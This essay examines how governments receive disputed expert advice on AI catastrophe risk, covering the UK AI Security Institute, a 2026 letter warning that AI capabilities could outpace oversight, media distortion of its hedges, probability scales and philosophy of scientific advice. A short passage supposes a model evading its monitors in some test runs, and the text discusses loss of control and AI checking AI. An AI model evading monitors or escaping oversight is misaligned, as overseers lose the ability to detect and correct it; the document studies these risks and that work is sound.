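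Advisers can sell investments or recuse themselves from decisions, but neither step removes their convictions, and it would be a mistake to want it to. Christiano has spent years studying how AI systems might escape control, and Sacks has spent years watching technology companies grow. Both learned things a government could use, and both formed strong opinions in the process. Disclosure is easy here because each man has published his opinion. Officials can see from it which way an adviser leans, but whether he is too alarmed or too calm depends on how large the danger actually is.

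## The United Kingdom: from the 2023 taskforce to the 2026 letter to the prime minister

In April 2023 the technology investor Ian Hogarth published an essay in the Financial Times that called for a slower race towards "God-like AI", his term for a system powerful enough to escape human control and perhaps destroy humanity. About nine weeks later, Rishi Sunak's government made him chair of a new taskforce on the most advanced AI models. The taskforce grew into the AI Security Institute. In November 2026 the institute's directors wrote to Andy Burnham, the third prime minister it has served, warning that AI might advance faster than people can control it. Burnham made the letter public, so anyone can examine its wording, which is rarely possible with the advice American officials receive.

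### Hogarth and his advisory board

Hogarth had invested in dozens of AI start-ups, and he agreed to sell his holdings in companies that build large models. The British government therefore treated his investments more strictly than the White House later treated David Sacks's. The British government must have known Hogarth's opinions, since he had just published them in a national newspaper, and it may have chosen him because of them.

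To learn whether a job changes someone's judgement, researchers need a statement with a known date from before the person took the role, and Hogarth's essay is one. But it expresses a fear of "God-like AI" rather than a probability, so nobody can measure whether that fear grew or shrank in office. By September 2023 Hogarth was promising that the taskforce's work would also strengthen the British AI industry and demonstrate AI's benefits, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Industry and national security heavyweights to power UK’s Frontier AI Taskforce*. He may have become less worried, but it seems more likely that he was using the usual language of government press releases.

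The same release listed the seven members of his advisory board. Three were security officials, including the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and one was a senior doctor. The others were Matt Clifford, who was preparing an international AI summit for Sunak; Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton; and Paul Christiano. People who had campaigned or published on AI catastrophe were a minority, but almost all of the board's expertise on whether AI could escape control came from members who were already worried. None of the seven was known for arguing that others exaggerate the danger.

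The taskforce's partners tended to have similar views. They included the Center for AI Safety, which had organised a public statement on the risk of extinction, and ARC Evals, the testing project that Christiano's organisation had started. David Krueger, who by 2026 was calling for a halt to AI, helped plan the taskforce's research.

Board members had to disclose conflicts of interest and stay out of purchasing discussions that involved their companies. Like the US conflict-of-interest rules, these requirements did not mention members' beliefs.

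### Jade Leung and the institute

Sunak announced the institute at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. The government renamed it from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute in 2025. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, an Associated Press report, puts the American equivalent's budget at about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's.

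Before joining the government, Jade Leung helped found a research centre on AI governance in Oxford and worked at OpenAI. She became chief technology officer of the AI Security Institute and the prime minister's adviser on AI. In September 2026 the government named her vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to a separate AI taskforce. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) explains that she was giving up her two previous full-time jobs for personal reasons and taking a part-time fellowship at Stanford University.

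Four months earlier, she had said she was kept awake at night by "the relative speed of the technology compared to the institutions like governments" that must respond to it, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The November letter expressed much the same fear. Perhaps the institute's leaders began to worry about this because of its tests, or perhaps they already worried about it and interpreted the tests in that light. Their public statements are consistent with either explanation.

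### Two complaints about the institute

Shortly before the Bletchley summit, more than 100 trade unions, charities and researchers wrote to Sunak. They complained that the government was focusing on speculative catastrophes and letting AI companies shape the rules, while shutting out the workers and communities AI already affected. Critics have since continued to make versions of both complaints, arguing that one school of thought has captured British AI policy and that the institute is too close to the companies.

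The make-up of the first board and Bengio's later influence both support the complaint about a single school of thought. In 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, relied on an international report led by Bengio when he told Parliament that danger might come from AI models themselves as well as from people misusing them. He added in *Letter AI Security Institute* that nobody yet knew the full extent of these risks.

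Defenders can answer that the advisers did not behave like single-issue campaigners. Clifford wrote the Labour government's 2025 plan for expanding the use of AI. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, credits Leung with establishing "AI Growth Zones", areas meant to attract data centres. The institute also tests whether models can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, which matters even to people who think an AI takeover is impossible.

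In 2023 few people had studied the dangers of advanced AI for long unless they were worried about them. That only partly excuses the lack of sceptics on the board, because the government could have invited well-qualified ones. One or two of them would have had some of the effect that Mandel and Barnes credit to sceptical readers in Canadian intelligence.

The Star traces the institute to a 2023 meeting at which Sunak heard from the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled them saying that the pace of development surprised even them. The three companies then promised the taskforce deep access to their models. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the UK government justifies the arrangement by arguing that companies' own safety research follows no common standard, and that only a government has the secret knowledge needed to test for threats to national security.

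But the institute has no legal power to enforce promises of access. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* cites a Financial Times report from September 2026 that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. If that is right, it suggests that relations are not always friendly, and that the institute depends on companies' goodwill and so has a reason not to annoy them.

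Parliament has also had trouble getting access. The House of Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to the institute's director that a July request to meet was not confirmed until September. In October, Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, described the institute as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grew.

### "Kill many humans"

In June 2023 Clifford told TalkTV that biological and cyber attacks could "kill many humans – not all humans", given where he expected AI models to be in two years. Verdict, a technology news site, opened its article by claiming that AI could produce advances that kill many people within two years and that society might have just two years to save the world.

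Clifford had said that models might be capable of creating such threats in two years. News reports turned this into a prediction of when the deaths would happen, and then into a deadline for saving the planet, although he had said that these threats would not kill everyone. He had also placed the forecast that AI would overtake human intelligence within two years at the "bullish end of the spectrum", meaning among the faster forecasts. He responded on Twitter that the subject involved a wide range of views and a lot of nuance.

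Verdict also reported that he gave extinction a "zero" percentage chance, but other reports of the interview quoted him as saying "not zero", which is probably what he said. The difference matters a great deal when scoring forecasts, because a forecast of exactly zero receives an infinite logarithmic penalty if the event happens.

To score the remark, we would have to turn it into a question with a definite answer by June 2025. There are several ways to do that, and they give different answers:

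| Question | Answer | Does it match what Clifford said? |
|---|---|---|
| Has an attack that depended on AI killed at least 1,000 people? | No known case | No, he described what models could make possible, not an attack he expected |
| Has an AI model outperformed virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting? | Yes, OpenAI's o3 by April 2025 | Partly, but a good test score is not a deadly threat |
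| Do AI models help beginners with the main tasks in reconstructing a virus? | No clear benefit in the trial of models from mid-2025 | Partly, but a trained attacker might benefit more than a beginner |

A reader could use the table to call Clifford either alarmist (top row) or prescient (middle row). The question's author also has to choose a number for "many", and 1,000 is arbitrary. Even a perfectly worded question would not let anyone score Clifford's statement, because he said only "could" and gave no probability.

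### The letter

On 29 November 2026 Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, and Nate Burnikell, its director of research, sent Burnham a four-page letter. They published it the next day at Burnham's request, and he read parts of it that day to the Liaison Committee, a group of MPs who chair other committees. The two directors warned that AI companies already use AI to build their next models, and that there is "evidence that this is accelerating development" (Self 2026, *Burnham*).

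The business magazine Inc. Russia summarises the reasoning. If AI systems write more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies will have to let other AI systems do the checking. Errors those systems miss may then affect the next generation of models. This could happen well before AI can build its successors without human help. Companies also use their strongest models internally for months before release, so a government may learn late what those models can do.

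Much of the letter's evidence came from AI companies. Anthropic estimated that its Claude models led 26% of its AI research work in August, up from under 1% in February. OpenAI reported that its average researcher directed AI agents that did the equivalent of nearly six eight-hour days of work each day, up from about half a day's worth at the start of the year. According to Inc. Russia, the letter acknowledges that many of these figures are the developers' own assessments, and that progress could slow if computing power or training data runs short, or if AI systems remain bad at interpreting ambiguous results.

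De Zoete and Burnikell believed, though they remained "highly uncertain", that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them" if development stayed on its present path, and that this might lead to significant harm.

### What probability the sentence conveys

British intelligence analysts have a standard vocabulary for such judgements. Their professional head publishes a "probability yardstick", which gives each phrase a numerical band. (The United Nations' climate panel has a similar scale with different bands.)

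| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–100% |

The gaps between the bands are deliberate, and discourage arguments about whether 52% counts as likely.

The letter's sentence uses none of these phrases. A reader who stresses "we believe" might take it to mean "likely" (55% to 75%), while one who stresses "could" might read it as "realistic possibility". Its literal meaning is only that the signatories believe the outcome is possible, which fits any probability above zero. Mandel and Barnes had to exclude Canadian forecasts that used "could" from their main analysis for this reason.

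"Highly uncertain" does not narrow the range much. British analysts rate their confidence in a judgement as low, moderate or high, separately from its probability, and the phrase most naturally means low confidence. A person can have low confidence in an estimate of 10% or of 60%. Low confidence means new evidence could easily change the estimate, not that the event is unlikely.

The harm is a further step. If $O$ means that capabilities outrun oversight and $H$ means significant harm, the probability of harm by this route is

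$$P(O)\times P(H \mid O)$$

A reader who takes both steps as remote chances gets a combined probability of at most 0.25%. Reading both as realistic possibilities gives 16% to 25%, and reading both as likely gives 30% to 56%. All three readings would be reasonable, but none gives a probability of extinction, since "significant" harm could mean a long failure of hospital computers.

The sentence would be hard to score even with a number attached, because it has no deadline. It also applies only "on the current course", so if Burnham acts on it and nothing goes wrong, nobody will know whether it was true. There is also no agreed test for when capabilities have overtaken oversight, and a pessimist could argue that they already have.

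Using the yardstick would have fixed some of this but created another problem, because its bottom band is too wide for this subject. The median sceptic in the 2023 adversarial collaboration gave 0.12%, and the median AI researcher that year gave 5%. Both would be a "remote chance", although the second is about 40 times the first. Christiano's 15% chance of losing control within three years would be "highly unlikely", and a busy minister who read that might well turn to something else.

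### From the letter to the headlines

Burnham kept the hedges when he read out the conclusion, but one passage differs from the letter. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* quotes him telling MPs there is evidence "that this is an accelerating development". The letter had claimed that using AI makes AI development faster. The quoted version claims only that this use of AI is spreading faster, which is less alarming and easier to prove. Either Burnham misread the line or someone misheard him.

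He also used stronger language of his own, telling MPs that the world was approaching a "dangerous tipping point", though he said it was not "all doom". He linked the warning to a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, saying that the attack had used AI tools. The perpetrators remained unknown, but the attack was evidence that people misuse AI, not that AI escapes control.

News coverage conveyed less of the uncertainty as the claim spread. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, kept the words "highly uncertain". The Associated Press wrote that the institute believed the claim "though is not certain", which would also be true of someone who was 95% sure. About two days later, LBC's *AI minister says he’s worried about risk of human extinction* quoted the claim without mentioning uncertainty.

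*UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), on the Bangladeshi news site bdnews24, attributed the claim to Burnham himself and changed "could" to "may". ITPro's headline, *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, added "soon". Polish Express' *Burnham apeluje o globalne działania dotyczące AI. Sytuacja jest alarmująca* reported that, according to Burnham's advisers, the technology was close to slipping out of human control.

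The largest change came from the news aggregator HeadTopics, in its summary of a Daily Mail article. In *PM Andy Burnham Lacks AI Urgency Amid Warnings of Recursive Self-Improvement Risks*, the institute's directors warn that systems "have advanced beyond meaningful human control", which the letter had described only as a highly uncertain possibility. Most of the larger outlets stayed much closer to the original, so a careful reader could still have found out what the letter claimed.

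### The reception

When Times Radio asked Narayan whether he shared an expert's fear of human extinction, he replied, "I'm incredibly worried about it." His answer went well beyond the letter's conclusion about "harm". *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (Barker, 2026) reports that on 2 December he also advised people to open a second bank account in case of cyberattacks. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic in September, predicted on the BBC that the following year would bring a very large number of hacking incidents. Stuart Harvey, who runs a software company, told ITPro that Britain should consider making transparency a condition of operating there.

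Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and said he would seek an agreement among the G20 countries in November 2027 on human control, openness about risks, independent checks and preventing misuse. Decisions like these have few downsides and would be sensible whether the probability of catastrophe were 5% or 50%, so a precise estimate hardly matters. It would matter much more if he were deciding whether to stop a company from training its next model.

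He had consulted Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind the day before the date on the letter. It was reasonable to ask them how worried they were, but Amodei's agreement with the institute would be weak confirmation, because the institute had relied partly on Anthropic's figures. On the day of the hearing, Amodei said that Anthropic would delay the next stage of developing its latest model by six weeks to strengthen the model's safety. Delaying a product is costly, so it is better evidence of sincere concern than a statement is, but it is not better evidence of how large the danger is.

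### What the tests add

Fischer-Nielsen (2026) introduces the letter's writers to Danish readers under the headline *De ved mest om AI-sikkerhed i verden* ("They know the most about AI safety in the world"). This is an argument from authority, and the weak link between expertise and accurate forecasts elsewhere is a reason not to rely on it. The AI Security Institute's test results are better evidence. It has tested leading models since November 2023, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* brings together two years of results.

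ITPro reports that the institute found the length of the cyber tasks that AI could complete on its own to be doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the doubling time was under five months. If a model can manage a one-hour task today, doubling every eight months would bring it to eight hours in two years, and doubling every five months would bring it to

$$2^{24/5} \approx 28 \text{ hours}$$

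Tests like these can contradict the people who run them. They can also support specific advice that a company can act on without holding any opinion about extinction. In April 2026, Kendall and Jarvis warned business leaders in *AI cyber threats* that AI could increasingly find software weaknesses without rare human expertise. The two ministers cited the institute's finding that Anthropic's Mythos was "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than earlier models (Wiggin, *Cyber security government publishes open letter to businesses*).

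The November letter starts from similar evidence but goes much further:

| Claim | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Newer models complete longer cyber tasks | The institute's tests |
| Using AI speeds up the development of AI | Largely the companies' own figures |
| No reliable evidence shows that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems | The institute's review of those techniques, and the absence of evidence |
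| Capabilities could outrun oversight | Judgement |
| The result could be significant harm | Judgement |

Even the top row involves some judgement, because somebody has to choose the tasks and estimate how long they would take a person. The claims in the lower rows also depend on the assumptions that the trend will continue, that skill at hacking is evidence about AI in general, and that oversight will not improve at the same rate.

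The last of these is the least well supported. The letter's conclusion compares two speeds, but the published doubling times measure only one. Researchers could measure part of the other by planting faults in AI-written code and recording what share reviewers find as the amount of code grows. The institute planned to propose voluntary industry standards on monitoring within weeks of the letter, and could ask companies to report such results. If reviewers kept finding the same share as the models improved, this would be evidence against the warning, while a steep fall would make the warning much harder to dismiss.

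## Ways of giving governments disputed probabilities

The AI Security Institute's directors sent Andy Burnham a judgement without a probability. Christiano included probabilities with his warning, but in a footnote that at least one reporter left out. Ministers also hear from experts whose estimates are a hundred times higher or lower. Advisers could supply the probability and leave elected politicians to decide what risk is worth taking, but philosophers have argued since the 1950s about whether advisers can divide the work that way.

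### Can an adviser report only the facts?

In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the American philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists can't avoid making value judgments. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so scientists must decide when it is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. Someone checking that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison should demand more certainty than someone checking a batch of belt buckles. Rudner wondered how high a probability of avoiding an uncontrollable chain reaction the Manhattan Project's scientists had required before detonating the first atomic bomb, and why they thought it was high enough.

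In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), Richard Jeffrey replied that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. Suppose tests suggest that a batch of polio vaccine contains no live virus. A doctor wants to give it to children, and a vet wants to give it to monkeys. If the scientist declares the batch safe by the vet's standard, children may be at risk. If the scientist rejects it by the doctor's standard, the vet loses a usable vaccine. A scientist who says only that the batch is 99.9% likely to be clean lets each of them decide whether to use it.

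Rudner had anticipated this reply. He wrote that a scientist who reports a probability of 99.9% accepts the hypothesis that the probability is 99.9%, and so must again decide whether the evidence is strong enough. Jeffrey denied that scientists have to accept that hypothesis either, but he considered the objection one of the most serious difficulties for his view. He also admitted that his solution assumes a satisfactory theory of how evidence supports a probability.

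A laboratory can manage this problem for vaccine batches by testing more samples and learning how often the batches it passed turned out to be contaminated, but nobody can do the same for AI catastrophe. A minister advised as Jeffrey recommends would receive 0.12% from one group of careful forecasters and 20% from another, with no track record to show which to believe. Jeffrey's reply to Rudner works only if the decision-maker can trust the probability.

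Jeffrey also considered the statistician Abraham Wald's minimax rule, which uses no probabilities and means choosing the action with the smallest worst-case loss. Suppose a catastrophe would be a loss of 1,000, and a policy that removes a tenth of the risk would itself add a loss of 1. If AI is certain to be lethal without the policy, the expected loss is 1,000 without it and $1 + 0.9 \times 1{,}000 = 901$ with it. A government following minimax would therefore adopt the policy, and would do so for any added loss below 100, even if the chance that AI is lethal were one in a billion. Jeffrey called minimax an unprofitable extreme of caution as a general rule. He thought it might sometimes be appropriate but said nobody had explained when.

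In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), the philosopher Heather Douglas raised a different objection to Jeffrey's division of labour. Scientists make uncertain choices about methods, what to record as data and how to interpret it long before they have a probability to report. Her main example, which she also uses in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, is a 1978 study of rats given dioxin, an industrial pollutant. Over the next 14 years, three groups of experts re-examined the same slides of rat liver and reached different conclusions about how many showed cancer. Counting doubtful slides as cancer makes dioxin look more dangerous and may lead to needless regulation, while counting them as healthy may leave people exposed. An industry-sponsored re-examination found less cancer, and officials in Maine relied on it to weaken the state's water standards.

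People who test AI systems face the same choice. Suppose a model clearly evades its monitors in 4 of 200 runs and might be doing so in another 16. A strict tester would report 2% and a lenient one 10%. An official who sees only one of those figures is relying on the tester's view of whether false alarms or missed evasions are worse. Publishing both figures, with the records of the doubtful runs, would largely solve this problem, though the official would still depend on someone's choice of what to test for.

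The wider dispute is now about when Jeffrey's ideal is achievable. *Making Uncertainties Explicit* defends it where choices of method add little further uncertainty and the audience is unlikely to misunderstand or manipulate the result. Forecasts of AI catastrophe fall well short of both conditions. Katie Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, argues that advisers can't avoid value judgements in practice, partly because of the form in which they have to communicate. For example, an adviser whose estimate is between 8% and 12% may have to choose between an official phrase that stops at 10% and one that goes higher. The choice depends on whether it would be worse to alarm the minister needlessly or to reassure them wrongly. The speakers in a July 2026 talk at the AAP Conference, a philosophy meeting in Australia, add that scientists help choose which policies and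 outcomes a government considers.

Although these objections show that no adviser can be entirely neutral, separating the estimate from the recommendation can still be useful. An adviser who says "10%, for these reasons" gives a minister more to examine than one who says only that the risk is unacceptable.

### Advocates and honest brokers

Advisers also influence a government through the options they mention. In *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, the last chapter of *The Honest Broker* (2007), the political scientist Roger Pielke distinguishes "issue advocates", who use their expertise to promote one course of action, from "honest brokers of policy alternatives", who set out the courses available. A critical review of the book in American Scientist (2008) retells his example of a visitor looking for somewhere to eat. An issue advocate steers the visitor to a favourite restaurant,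 and an honest broker describes all the restaurants in town. Pielke also describes two other roles. The pure scientist stays out of the choice and might describe a healthy diet, and the science arbiter answers factual questions when asked.

David Krueger's call for a halt to AI development is open issue advocacy. An honest broker would list a government's options, from doing nothing to compulsory testing, limits on computing power and a full pause, and describe the likely effects of each.

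Pielke considers the role of open advocates noble in a democracy, but he objects to "stealth" advocates, who present a political preference as though science had settled it. In a later series with the same title as the chapter, he doubts that one person can easily be an honest broker, because everyone has biases and people rarely know everything relevant to a policy. He recommends committees with good access to policymakers.

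Pielke's framework depends on a contrast between two kinds of political question. When a tornado is approaching, people in a building agree about what they want and only need to know where it is heading. More facts won't settle an argument about abortion. He thinks scientists do harm when they treat the second kind as though it were the first.

The American Scientist reviewer objects that knowledge moves questions from one category to the other. Climate research, for instance, turned the burning of carbon from a matter of lifestyle into one of public harm. The reviewer also denies that more options are always better. In Britain, the Warnock committee's 1984 report limited embryo research to the first 14 days after fertilisation, and this negotiated limit on the options calmed a bitter dispute. The reviewer would rather have experts be honest brokers of *scientific* alternatives and disclose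 how uncertain they are.

Pielke also accuses a committee, the United Nations' climate panel, of stealth advocacy, according to *Can Science Policy Advice Be Disinterested?* in Issues in Science and Technology. Keeping quiet isn't a safe alternative, because people may interpret even silence as advocacy, as Messling points out in a thesis on advocacy by climate scientists.

AI catastrophe fits neither of Pielke's examples. As with the tornado, people largely agree that they don't want to die, but nobody has an equivalent of radar to show whether a catastrophe is coming. People also disagree about how much progress to give up for a given reduction in risk, and better detection wouldn't settle that. The reviewer's version of the honest broker seems more useful here, because a list of policies is of limited help to a minister who can't tell which of them the evidence supports.

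### When the probability decides the policy

A minister doesn't always need to know whose probability is right. Suppose a policy costs $c$ and removes a share $r$ of the risk, and a catastrophe would cost $L$. On costs and benefits alone, the policy is worthwhile if the probability of catastrophe $p$ satisfies

$$p > \frac{c}{rL}$$

If the policy costs 1 and removes a tenth of the risk of a catastrophe that would cost 1,000, it is worth adopting when the probability of catastrophe is above 1%. The sceptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration put the probability at 0.12%, so they would expect the policy to save 0.12 and would reject it. The concerned group put it at 20%, so they would expect the policy to save 20 and would adopt it. If a catastrophe would cost 10,000, the threshold falls to 0.1%. The sceptics would then expect to save 1.2 and the concerned group 200, so both would adopt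 the policy without changing their forecasts.

The accuracy of the forecasts matters only when the threshold falls between them, and how much it matters then varies. The next table shows results for different policy costs, again assuming a loss of 1,000 and a policy that removes a tenth of the risk. The last column gives the most the minister should pay to find out which group is right, assuming the minister thinks each is equally likely to be.

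| Cost of policy | Threshold | Sceptics (0.12%) | Concerned (20%) | Value of knowing who is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1% | Adopt | Adopt | 0 |
| 1 | 1% | Reject | Adopt | 0.44 |
| 10 | 10% | Reject | Adopt | 4.94 |
| 30 | 30% | Reject | Reject | 0 |

The groups disagree in both middle rows. At a cost of 1, a minister who is unsure which group is right should still adopt the policy, because the average of the two forecasts is about 10%, ten times the threshold. If the sceptics are right, the minister has wasted only 0.88. At a cost of 10, the decision is almost evenly balanced, and knowing which group is right would be worth about half the policy's cost.

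The calibration of forecasts matters most for expensive policies. It matters much less for cheap ones, such as reporting rules or tests before release, which may be worthwhile under almost any estimate of the risk. A minister choosing between cheap measures can spend less time on whose forecast to trust and more on whether the measures work.

One objection is that people dispute the size of the loss as much as the probability. If the policy costs £10 billion, a catastrophe that costs 10,000 times as much would cost £100 trillion, a little more than the world produces in a year. The end of humanity is presumably worse than losing one year's output, so the loss should be put higher, but how much higher depends on whether to count people who would otherwise be born later and how much weight to give them. Someone who counts all future generations could put the loss at a billion times the policy's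 cost, which lowers the threshold to one in a hundred million. Almost any policy that might help then passes, including policies that contradict each other. Counting only people now alive gives a much higher threshold. No tournament or survey can settle whom to count, because that depends on what people value.

The policy's effect is also disputed, but this gets less attention. Narayanan and Kapoor think that restrictions on AI could increase the danger. Suppose a policy has a 60% chance of removing a tenth of the risk and a 40% chance of adding a tenth. On average, it removes $0.6 \times 10\% - 0.4 \times 10\% = 2\%$ of the risk, and the probability of catastrophe needed to justify it rises from 1% to 5%. If the two outcomes were equally likely, the average reduction would be zero, and no probability of catastrophe would justify the policy. Two experts who both put that probability at 20%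 could therefore disagree about whether to adopt the policy.

The calculation can still be useful despite these disputes. If advisers listed each policy with its cost, its likely effect and the probability of catastrophe above which it is worthwhile, a minister could see which choices depend on the disputed forecast, and nobody would have to agree on a probability first. The list would not fully satisfy people who object to deciding on costs and benefits alone, but they could at least see what the rest of the argument was about.

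### The climate panel's two scales

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has the most developed system for communicating disputed science to governments. Its *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out one scale for likelihood, which uses phrases with numerical ranges, and another for confidence, which has five steps from very low to very high. Confidence depends on the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence, and on how far experts agree.

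Earlier versions of the guidance had mixed confidence with likelihood. The National Research Council's *Advancing the Science of Climate Change* (2010) lists an older scale on which "high confidence" meant about an 8 in 10 chance of being correct. A finding that something was "likely", with high confidence, therefore contained two probabilities, and readers had to work out whether to multiply them. The 2010 guidance expressed confidence only in words.

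The IPCC's distinction between likelihood and confidence would be useful for AI, because a minister ought to know whether "very unlikely" rests on strong evidence or very little. Confidence in any estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe would have to be low under the IPCC's criteria.

Its likelihood phrases work less well at the low end, where the disputed AI forecasts fall. "Exceptionally unlikely" covers 0% to 1%, "very unlikely" 0% to 10% and "unlikely" 0% to 33%. These would at least separate the sceptics' 0.12% from the median AI researcher's 5%, whereas British intelligence's vocabulary puts both in the same band. But the ranges overlap, so "unlikely" fits both of these forecasts and the concerned group's 20%. Canada in Changing Climate's *Confidence levels and likelihood statements used in this report*, which borrows the scales, also describes their boundaries as "fuzzy".

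Katharine Mach, who helped write the guidance, concluded with colleagues in 2017 that the teams behind the fifth IPCC assessment had related confidence to likelihood in different ways, and not transparently. *Navigating confidence–precision trade-offs in assessment* defends one proposed repair, which is to let authors give a wide range with high confidence or a narrower one with less. An AI panel might have high confidence that the risk is between 0.01% and 50%, and low confidence that it is between 1% and 10%. Though wide, the first range would be enough for a policy with a threshold of 0.005%, and officials would need to debate the narrower range only for policies that depend on it.

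The larger problem is that readers misunderstand the IPCC's probability phrases. David Budescu, a psychologist at Fordham University, and his colleagues asked people what probability each phrase conveyed. "Very unlikely" officially means less than 10%, but members of the public took it to mean 41% on average, according to Mother Jones' *It Is “Very Likely” That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014). Fordham University reports that the vast majority took "very likely" to mean around 70%, when it means over 90%. In a study of 24 countries, the researchers also found that people read the phrases as closer to 50% than intended. People's existing opinions about climate change affected how they read them.

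Putting the numerical range beside the phrases helped, but most readers still misunderstood them. FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language* reports that, among about 10,000 people in that study, only 27% understood the phrases as the IPCC intended without the range, and 40% did with it. Ministers may do better because they have staff to explain the phrases, but the public they answer to does not have that help.

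Whether a phrase is positive or negative also affects how people interpret it. In the experiments in *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, people read about an imaginary round-table discussion. They more often thought a scientist was disagreeing with colleagues if the scientist used a negative phrase like "unlikely" rather than a positive one with a similar meaning. An AI panel that unanimously called a catastrophe "unlikely" might therefore sound divided. Saying "a 5% chance" avoids this and also prevents readers from interpreting the probability as 41%.

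The drawback of using numbers is that 5% looks like a measurement. The IPCC's separate confidence label is the best available remedy, but only if newspapers print it. Given how they treated "highly uncertain" in their coverage of Burnham's letter, some probably won't.

### The International AI Safety Report and its chair

The International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, is AI's nearest equivalent to an IPCC assessment. More than 30 countries and organisations back it, and about 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in 2026. Its writers summarise research and leave policy recommendations to governments. To pick out good research for the first edition, they considered peer review but also judged each work's originality, its impact and how openly its authors described their methods. That is sensible in a field where much of the work appears outside journals, but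 it gives the writers the kind of discretion that worries Douglas.

The 2026 edition reports that experts disagree about loss of control. The Irish Times' *‘You should freak out’* quotes the passage, which says that some "believe that outcomes as extreme as the extinction of humanity are plausible" while others find them implausible.

Words such as "some" and "plausible" are fair to both sides and avoid the false precision of a single number, but they are vague. "Some" could mean 3% of experts or 90%, and "plausible" could mean a 0.1% chance or a 50% one. A sceptic who puts the probability at 0.12% and a worried researcher who puts it at 20% could both endorse the same wording. The distribution of experts' answers would be more useful to a minister. In AI Impacts' fourth survey, for example, about half of the respondents gave a probability of at least 10%. That figure has faults of its own,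 such as the low response rate, but readers can see them and allow for them, which they can't do with a word like "some".

Bengio is also a campaigner. He signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that works on safer kinds of AI, and signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. In Pielke's terms he is an issue advocate who also leads an attempt at honest brokering, and he is not a stealth advocate, because he has hidden neither role.

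It is harder to tell whether Bengio's opinions influence the assessment. The contributing countries nominate an advisory panel, and the passage on extinction is much calmer than his public statements, which suggests that the process restrains him. But influence over an assessment comes mostly through setting its agenda and choosing its writers, which a reader can't detect from a single sentence. To remove the doubt, governments could appoint a co-chair who thinks the danger is exaggerated. If the text then stayed the same, that would be strong evidence against Bengio's critics, while a change would suggest that the chair's views do affect it.

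### The rules for the UN and EU panels

In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has formal rules about independence. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity for three years, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. They must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest. The Assembly wants their annual summary to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", which is similar to the IPCC's aim to be relevant to policy but neutral about it.

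The European Union's AI Act provides for a scientific panel that advises the European Commission and can alert it to dangers from the most capable models. Its members must be independent of any company that provides AI systems, take no instructions from anyone, and publish a declaration of their interests. This is stricter than the UN's rule, which only asks people to disclose company ties. The EU rule therefore excludes some of the people who know the newest models best, because they work for the companies that build them.

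The Commission also hires outside contractors, to whom the panel's rules don't apply. The Irish Times reports that in late 2025 the Commission gave contracts to METR, EquiStamp and Epoch AI to help officials notice signs of a loss of control over AI. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon. The EU's ordinary procurement rules cover contractors' conflicts of interest, but not their leaders' beliefs about AI catastrophe.

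"I am an expert telling you, you should freak out," Beth Barnes, who runs METR, told the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2025. She also said she would expect the world in general to agree that getting AI's benefits sooner is not worth a risk of civilisation's destruction measured in whole percentage points. Estimating the size of the risk falls within her expertise, but whether the benefits justify it is the kind of judgement that Jeffrey wanted to leave to the person making the decision. Plenty of people would agree with her, which is a reason for a government to adopt her view but doesn't make it a technical finding. The Commission can largely separate the risk estimate from the judgement about what risk is acceptable if it uses METR's tests and sets the thresholds itself.

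None of these bodies has a rule about holding strong views. Barring campaigners would exclude many of the people who have studied the danger longest, and favour those who hold equally strong views but have kept them private. Requiring a mixture of views seems more practical than requiring people to have none.

### What might improve the advice

The easiest remedy is to make advisers publish forecasts on questions that resolve soon, which can quickly expose gross overconfidence. Suppose an adviser rates 20 independent statements as 90% likely. A calibrated adviser has only about a 1% chance of getting 14 or fewer right. For an adviser like the officials in Friedman's surveys, whose 90% statements were true 57% of the time, the chance is 92%. These forecasts can't show who is right about catastrophe, since short-run accuracy in the 2022 tournament had no measurable relation to forecasts of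 long-run risk. Somebody else would have to choose the questions, because advisers would be tempted to pick easy ones. Eminent scientists may also refuse to be tested, and a government that needs them will probably excuse them.

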